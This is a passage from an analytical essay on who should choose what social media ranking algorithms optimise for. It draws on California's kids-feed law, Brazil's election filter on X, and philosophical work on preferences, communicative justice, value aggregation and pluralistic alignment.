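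Later in August, Davila again refused to pause the law, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports, and the companies turned to the Ninth Circuit. Meta told that court it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" unless the restrictions were blocked, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026). The two sides were still filing arguments in October.

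The most important objection for teenagers concerns their own rights rather than the companies'. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and two other organisations argue that recommendations help young people find other people's speech and reach an audience for their own. A gay teenager in a small town, for example, might not know which accounts to search for and might not want to ask a parent for permission. This objection holds even if a feed is not the company's own speech.

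California replies that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children", as quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). The law also doesn't remove any posts, and parents can allow the feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, California assumes that minors' feeds are so moreish that longer sessions make them worse off. That may be true of many teenagers, but the law applies equally to those who use the feed well. The parents most likely to refuse consent may also include those whose children most need information from outside the family.

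### A Brazilian election rule written into code

Brazil's electoral court requires platforms to keep official candidate accounts out of recommendations during the campaign. X complied on August 16, 2026 by adding a filter called Brazil2026ElectionFilter (The Brazilian Report, 2026). It keeps posts from listed accounts out of the For You feeds of users who don't follow those accounts, regardless of the posts' content. The posts stay on the candidates' profiles.

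The court aims for a form of balance. Brazilian election law treats exposure during a campaign as a limited resource that candidates must account for, so a recommendation works like free, unrationed airtime. The Brazilian Report cites an audit of 323 automated TikTok accounts during the 2024 American campaign as a reason for concern. Accounts set up to look Republican received about 11.5% more content matching their politics than those set up to look Democratic, and engagement did not explain the gap.

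Florida's law would have stopped platforms from reducing candidates' reach, while Brazil's court orders them to reduce it. Both could claim to be protecting elections from a private company's ranker. The Brazilian court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, also prohibits providers of AI systems from letting those systems rank or recommend candidates, even when a user requests it (*Resolução nº 23.755*, 2026).

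Sarah B. Rogers, an American under secretary of state, called X's filter "censorship". Renata Gil, a judge who directs the electoral court's international affairs, told The Brazilian Report that the court was not asking X to remove anything, only to stop recommending candidates to people who did not follow them. She is right that this differs from deletion. But Veja's *Governo Trump acusa Brasil de censura após rede social alterar algoritmo* (2026) reports that X expected candidates' visibility and reach to fall, which could matter a great deal to a little-known candidate.

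Equal treatment also doesn't give candidates equal audiences. If one candidate has two million followers and another has 2,000, the filter applies to both, but the first can still reach a thousand times as many people, while the second has lost a way to reach new ones. The rule exempts paid promotion, but X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) states that the platform bans political advertising in Brazil. The filter also doesn't cover supporters or critics, so X could recommend an attack on a candidate to millions of people and withhold the candidate's reply from everyone who wasn't already a follower.

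Even this precise rule proved hard to carry out. On August 25 the filter's public list contained 665 accounts, although candidates had declared at least 2,107, according to Tarde's *X descumpre filtro do TSE e recomenda perfis de candidatos*. So for the first nine days of the campaign, the filter did not stop X from recommending about two-thirds of the declared accounts, including those of two presidential candidates. Publishing the code made the error much easier to find. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo compared the list with the official register and found candidates' posts in For You. After Folha asked about the gap, X expanded the list to almost 2,400 accounts on the evening of August 25.

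President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's coalition complained to the electoral court, and Judge André Mendonça gave X 24 hours to explain. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *André Mendonça exige explicações do X sobre falhas no filtro de candidatos*, he wrote that the law did not appear to let platforms choose which accounts to cover. X admitted that it hadn't updated the list between August 14 and 25, and said it had needed time to analyse the court's data.

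X also asked the court to suspend the rule. Its filing, quoted in TNOnline's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE e pede suspensão de filtro*, argued that the rule can create the inequality it is supposed to prevent, because a candidate who declares an account correctly loses recommendations while a rival who omits or mistypes one may keep them. X had an interest in shifting the blame, since its own delay explains most of the missing accounts, but the rule does have this weakness. At the end of August, Judge Dias Toffoli suspended the online campaign of presidential candidate Renan Santos, who had declared 16 accounts, including one with 2.4 million followers, twelve days after registering his candidacy. Toffoli also cut off Santos's public campaign money and barred him from debates.

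## Who should choose the target

Brazil's electoral court, X's staff, several groups of academics and a few hundred people using sliders have all chosen what a ranker should serve. The table compares their choices. A question mark indicates a likely drawback that nobody measured.

| Case | Who chose | What they measured | Who bore the cost | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's For You feed | X | Predicted replies, likes, reports and so on | Readers shown arguments they didn't want | Users, by tapping "not interested" or leaving |
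| Facebook's meaningful interactions | Executives | Points for comments, reactions and shares | Readers, many of whom said their feeds got worse | Staff, and the public after a leak |
| Feeds instructed in words | Users, within limits Meta sets | Match with the request, plus predicted engagement | People harmed by posts that others request (?) | The user |
| Community Notes | X wrote the rule and volunteers apply it | Agreement between opposed raters | Readers of false posts whose correction one side rejects | Either camp of raters |
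| Jigsaw's compassion score | Researchers, with seven raters | Wording | People with good reason to be angry (?) | Publishers, by not using it |
| Diversified feed on Bluesky | Researchers | Posting frequency and tone | Frequent posters | Journal referees |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Researchers and judges | Mainly polarization | Participants, whose experience got slightly worse | Participants, by leaving |
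| Feeds weighted by values | Users, from a list researchers chose | Values expressed in posts | Authors whose values few readers want to see (?) | The user |
| China's provisions | The state | Prominence of approved content | Readers, and critics of the government | Hardly anyone in public |
| Brazil's election rule | The electoral court | Whether an account is on a list | Little-known candidates (?) | Platforms and candidates, in court |

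Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) point out in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that a recommender affects not only its users but also those who supply the items, people further along the chain (such as children whose teacher picks a recommended book), the company, and third parties who never use the system. Research has dealt almost entirely with users. In most rows of the table, whoever chose the target bore few of its drawbacks. Where users chose, the drawbacks probably fall on other people.

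Objections also had more effect when the people making them could see how the ranker worked. The referees of the Bluesky study and the journalists who checked X's election filter could see this. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could leave at any time, but they didn't know what they might be objecting to.

It helps to test arguments about who should choose on a case where two values conflict, because most of them sound reasonable until then. Suppose someone in the town posts: "The shopkeeper says the closure will ruin him. His last shop went bankrupt the year his wife left. He can manage ruin by himself." The facts are true. The bankruptcy is somewhat relevant to whether his forecast can be trusted, but the divorce is not, and the post will hurt him.

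### Letting users choose

People often confuse two arguments for letting users choose the target. The argument from autonomy is that adults have a right to decide what they read, even if they decide badly. The argument from welfare assumes that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. If so, a ranker that satisfies users' preferences is good for them, and nobody else has to define what is good for them.

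Respecting readers' autonomy seems to require more than letting them change a default. An American law once made the post office hold back what officials classed as "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 1965, in a case that *Respecting Listeners’ Autonomy* calls foundational for the right to receive speech. Although every ranker, unlike the post office, has to put something at the bottom, the case suggests that a setting hidden in a menu doesn't fully respect a reader's choice. But a right to choose one's own reading doesn't obviously include a right to have a company fetch posts that humiliate a neighbour.

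The argument from welfare is harder to defend. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives three reasons why behaviour is a poor guide to what an AI system should do. First, people want things that harm them. Second, they have preferences about other people, some of them malicious, and a system that counts these automatically can make others less free or less happy. Third, people adapt what they want to what they think they can get. The economist Amartya Sen observed that someone who has known only misfortune may accept it more easily. Suppose the town's newspaper closed ten years ago. Residents who have given up on local reporting won't look for it, so a ranker will treat it as something they don't care about.

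A ranker could instead serve the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. That might help the residents, who may not know that anyone still reports on the council. It wouldn't help the shopkeeper, because a perfectly informed person can still enjoy seeing him humiliated.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offers another repair, based on the idea that people have desires about their desires. A resident may want to read the post about the shopkeeper and also want not to act on that sort of desire. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order desire, and he connected free will with acting on the desires one wants to act on. On this view, a ranker that serves whichever desire shows up in clicks may fail to respect the resident's autonomy even while giving them what they chose. Impulses aren't always suspect, though, since someone can wholeheartedly approve of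 their own taste for gossip.

But second-order desires can be adaptive too. A woman who has been taught all her life that anger is unbecoming may wish she were less angry about her mother's bus stop. A ranker that helped her calm down would be serving the people who taught her this.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences shouldn't be treated as basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons, and the result varies with the situation. A single score works well enough for a narrow choice such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price, but not for a general feed, which puts a friend's bereavement next to an election and a joke. Preferences also change. A system can follow new preferences that come from learning something. But preferences that have drifted, or adapted to an addictive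 environment, aren't better informed than the old ones, and a system that serves them may end up manipulating people.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative is to hold each AI system to the standards of its role. A good assistant, for example, puts a person's values ahead of their momentary requests, lets those values develop, and doesn't harm others on the person's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write about assistants, but a ranker also has a role, perhaps close to a librarian's. Ranking by preference alone puts a cruel post first for anyone who would enjoy it, but a good librarian would not press it on people. The researchers want everyone affected, not only the user, to negotiate these standards.

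*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to follow users' behaviour, a political one drawn from the theorist Nancy Fraser. Marginalized groups often lack equal access to public debate and need spaces of their own. A recommender that maximizes engagement is good at connecting like-minded people, so it may help such groups form. But it also makes it easier for their harassers to gain attention.

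### Editorial freedom and competition

A company can claim the right to choose the target on two grounds. One is editorial freedom, which newspapers have and which American courts extend to at least some feeds. That freedom also lets private platforms shield people from a government that wants to choose for them. The other ground is competition, because readers who dislike one company's target can go elsewhere.

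Both grounds depend on there being many editors. *First Amendment Governance* quotes the Supreme Court's statement, in the Texas and Florida case, that citizens need "access to information from many sources". Persuasion's *Attention Is Power*, an opinion piece, argues that the dominant platforms have instead concentrated power in a few opaque algorithms.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that users' freedom to leave is a weak check on a platform's power. Once most people are on a network, someone who leaves loses access to the conversation and has no other to join. Platforms also harm people who never agreed to their terms. For example, a shopkeeper who deletes his account can't stop his neighbours from reading about his divorce. Lazar also rejects the claim that a ranking is merely the company's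 self-expression. By choosing the rules, a platform helps decide which of its users have power over others, and he thinks governing other people's relations is not a private act of speech.

Editors also put their names to their choices, and a company that wants an editor's freedom should at least admit that it is acting as an editor. Burke and colleagues note that platforms use labels like "Recommended for you", which suggest that only the user's interests count. Spotify says, at the bottom of its page on recommendations, that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence what it recommends. Burke and colleagues call such openness rare.

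A newspaper editor could print the shopkeeper's bankruptcy and cut the divorce, but a ranker can only decide where to put the whole post. One company might rank it low and another might rank it high, and whichever kept more readers would have the advantage. The shopkeeper's distress would affect the outcome only if enough readers minded it.

### What experts know

A ranker needs some information that no single user has. In Lazar's example, a man is trapped in a tank, and a thousand people each press a button that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flooding it. Each person adds very little risk, but the man has about a 63% chance of drowning. Posts that each have a tiny chance of radicalizing a reader work the same way, and only someone with data on many feeds could detect the effect.

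The usual objection to letting experts choose is that it is epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what people learn, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. Courts do this when they keep unreliable evidence from a jury. Stray and colleagues mention a case that shows why such paternalism is troubling. A platform might infer that a user has a particular disease and show them useful information early, but the user's privacy is a reason not to try to find out.

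Defenders can reply that every ranker selects, so there is no unfiltered feed for experts to interfere with. That is true, but people may accept that somebody has to choose and still resent a stranger choosing for their own good without telling them. Telling users what a ranker demotes, and why, would address part of this complaint.

A more serious difficulty is that expertise covers facts and effects but not how to weigh them against each other. An accountant can confirm the bankruptcy and a psychologist can estimate how badly the post will hurt, but neither was trained to judge how much humiliation a relevant fact justifies.

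Experience can also count as expertise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people a harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a classifier trained on their pooled judgements won't detect them either. People who have been mocked in public would probably recognise the cruelty in the shopkeeper's case better than the average reader, though they might be no better at judging whether the bankruptcy matters.

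### Fair principles and communicative justice

Gabriel thinks we should begin by looking for a fair way to choose principles while people disagree about morality, rather than by looking for the true morality. Even someone who had found the true morality couldn't convince everybody of it by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. He considers three fair ways to choose principles.

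The first approach looks for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. They would rule out a threat against the shopkeeper, but they give little guidance on how to rank lawful posts. Agreement on broader principles can also be shallow. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what these meant. Private companies had written the largest share of the guidelines.

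The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. Any of them might be the shopkeeper, a supplier deciding whether to give him credit, or a neighbour who enjoys the joke. They would probably want the bankruptcy to be easy to find and would see no reason to give the mockery extra reach, though this is a guess about imaginary people. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar device but concluded that rules should be judged by adding up everyone's interests, counting each equally, whereas Rawls gave priority to the worst off.

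The third approach is voting and public discussion. Unlike thought experiments, these produce a result that people actually endorse, which gives it legitimacy. Gabriel leaves open who should vote, and where, on a technology that crosses borders.

Lazar applies similar ideas to feeds. Posting is easy, so attention is the scarce good, and dividing a scarce good among equals is a matter of justice. Under his account of communicative justice, speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience, and platforms must serve audiences' interests, such as reliable information and entertainment, without serving disadvantaged groups worse than others. The good he stresses most is "civic robustness", the ability of people subject to some power to find one another and hold it to account.

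On this account, the cruel post has a weaker claim to attention than a similar post about the mayor's finances, because the shopkeeper has little power and exposing him does little for accountability. Lazar also describes harms that people cause only together. If a thousand neighbours like the post, none has done anything terrible, but the shopkeeper learns that the whole town is laughing at him. Punishing each neighbour would be disproportionate. Because the platform joined their actions together, Lazar would have it reduce the post's reach.

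He finds something wrong with every simple answer to who should decide. Platforms partly shape their users' preferences, and individual choices can't secure goods that people can only have together. He grants that chronological feeds are more egalitarian in one way, because nobody judges the merit of each post, but they leave users to do all the sorting. States are both the greatest threat to free communication and its main guarantor. He therefore wants democratic governments to set a broad mandate and stay out of daily decisions, which he thinks is roughly what the EU intends. An independent public body like the BBC could carry out the mandate, or private companies could if the law changed their incentives.

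He accepts that most people may not want to take part in governing a platform, and that companies may stage "participation theater" while keeping control. A broad mandate would also leave open how to weigh a gain in knowledge against a gain in enjoyment, so a company could comply with it and still choose the weights.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more detailed guidance from a population. They object both to averaging values and to favouring values that opposing groups share. They argue that people in different situations need different values, and that people learn. In their view, averaging cuts off that learning, and searching for common ground tends to produce vague statements like "The AI should always do the right thing".

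Their method has three steps:

- A chatbot interviews each person about a hard question and asks what they pay attention to when they face such choices. If the person offers a slogan, it asks about their own life. It then writes a "values card", a short list of things to attend to.
- The system shows people stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and asks whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the second value gets a link from the first.
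- PageRank, the method Google first used for web pages, scores the resulting network, called a moral graph. A value does well if people judge it wiser than values that themselves beat others.

In a trial, 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, considered how a chatbot should respond to questions about abortion, parenting and the weapons used in the Capitol riot. They typically took 15 minutes, and their answers produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links. About 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. A value from someone who had considered an abortion rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a plain vote count. This is only one example, so it is weak evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance.

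The main weakness is in the second step, where GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Agreement may therefore partly reflect persuasive writing, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's bias. They also left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases, and people may need guidance most in those cases.

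In the shopkeeper's case, people might agree that "say what bears on the decision and leave out the rest" is wiser than either plain honesty or plain kindness. That is good advice for the person writing the post, but a ranker can't follow it because it has to place the post as written. The Elysian's *Could AI make us wise?* describes hypothetical social feeds built on a moral graph, but the trial covered only a chatbot's answers.

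### What happens when a ranker averages people's weights

A simpler way to include everyone is to average their weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the theoretical case for something similar, a theorem by Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the system's do too. Suppose also that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Then it must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities:

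U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

For example, suppose half the town gives tradition a weight of 1 and independent thought a weight of −1, and the other half does the opposite. Everyone gives pleasure a weight of 0.1. The ranker can choose from many posts of three kinds: posts about tradition, labeled 6 for tradition; posts about independent thought, labeled 6 for independent thought; and jokes, labeled 4 for pleasure.

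| Kind of post | Score for the first half | Score for the second half | Score with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Independent thought | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Joke | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The opposing weights cancel, so a feed with ten places fills up with jokes. Neither half would have put any jokes in its own top ten, and the argument about the street no longer appears. No other ten posts would score higher with both halves, so the result isn't irrational. Each half minds this feed less than the one the other half would choose, but that falls well short of endorsing it.

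A small shift in the town's population can also change the whole feed. If the group that favours tradition grows to 53% of the town, the feed still consists entirely of jokes. At 54% it consists entirely of posts about tradition, and the other 46% see only what they asked to avoid. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns more generally that AI systems can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. Companies may do something similar less visibly when they train one model on many people's pooled judgements. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) says such pooling may build in one consensus set of values when people hold several.

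Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify averaging people's slider settings, because the settings aren't utilities. Someone who pushes every slider to the end affects the average more than someone who moves them slightly, though they may not care more.

Voting on the target avoids that problem but has another, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose one resident ranks truth above compassion above balance, a second ranks compassion above balance above truth, and a third ranks balance above truth above compassion. Two out of three prefer truth to compassion, two prefer compassion to balance, and two prefer balance to truth, so whichever target wins, a majority would prefer a different one. Gabriel cites later theorems, beginning with Kenneth Arrow's, showing that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one modest requirement for a reasonable rule.

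Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other rules, such as giving a veto to the people a decision affects most or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Either rule would protect the shopkeeper, but it would also let the mayor suppress an accurate report about the council.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A ranker can reflect several sets of values instead of merging them into one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this with language models, and each has a counterpart in ranking.

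An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. A feed built this way would include each reasonable view of the closure somewhere. It would need a post that doubts the shopkeeper's forecast, but a kinder one would be enough. Deciding which views are reasonable is the difficult part.

A steerable model faithfully adopts whatever perspective it is given. Sliders and typed requests let users steer their feeds in this way. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the approach as emphasizing "user sovereignty". Each reader's preferences would determine how the cruel post is ranked for them.

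A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A feed could likewise give views space in proportion to their support. If 5% of a town's residents like posts that mock people, about 5% of the town's feed might mock people. Such a feed would reflect public opinion accurately, but that doesn't seem a good enough reason to reserve space for cruelty.

Researchers have since built versions of all three for language models. Modular Pluralism combines a general model with several that represent particular communities, then uses another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to cover the range of views by itself. For steering, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models fitted to individual users and a method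 that adapts a model to a group using very little information. It also describes two benchmarks, based on opinion surveys, that test how well a model's answers match a population's.

*Whose Alignment?* applies steering to organizations. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's way of deciding were about equally accurate in their final decisions. Similarly, a ranker may produce a feed that looks right this month by following a rule other than the intended one that happens to give the same order. The two rules could give different orders when the posts change, so an auditor would need to examine how the ranker decides as well as what it shows.

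### Whether truth stands apart

These methods treat truth as one value among others, but there is a case for treating it differently. Whether the shopkeeper went bankrupt doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. If 70% of the town believes he didn't, they are wrong, and combining opinions fairly doesn't change that. Whether supporters and opponents of the closure should get equal space may have no such correct answer. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes five core values based on what human existence requires: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth.

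Lazar adds a political reason. People can hold power to account together only if nearly all of them have good information and know that the others do. Someone who chooses a feed full of falsehoods therefore makes this harder for their neighbours, which gives the neighbours some claim to a say in that choice.

A ranker that gives truth this position could defer to processes designed to produce trustworthy results, such as elections, rather than to a panel of experts. An essay on algorithmic amplification published by the Knight First Amendment Institute imagines someone who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he and many others said so on Twitter. Elections have elaborate rules for registering voters, preventing fraud, counting votes and announcing results, and people change those rules when they fail. Such processes often leave records that others can check. Deferring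 to them would also weaken the charge of paternalism.

However, a correct answer is of little use until somebody finds it and others accept it. Many Community Notes raters seem to distrust health agencies, however good the agencies' methods are. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a ranker that demotes likely disinformation may also demote material that part of the population trusts and wants, and they leave open whether this would be democratic. Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers, just as factual ones do. The practical difference may be that factual disputes more often have accepted tests. Court records would settle for almost anyone whether the bankruptcy happened, but no record shows how much it matters. Balance is also partly a factual matter when it means giving views space in proportion to the evidence for them.

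The most important limit of truth as a target is that it can't determine the order of true statements. The vehicle counts, the bankruptcy and the divorce are all accurate, so a ranker that scored only accuracy would rank them equally. It seems reasonable to reduce the reach of claims that a sound process has shown to be false, whatever users or voters prefer. For everything else, including the cruel post, somebody still has to choose among the other values, and knowing the facts doesn't give anyone a special right to make that choice.
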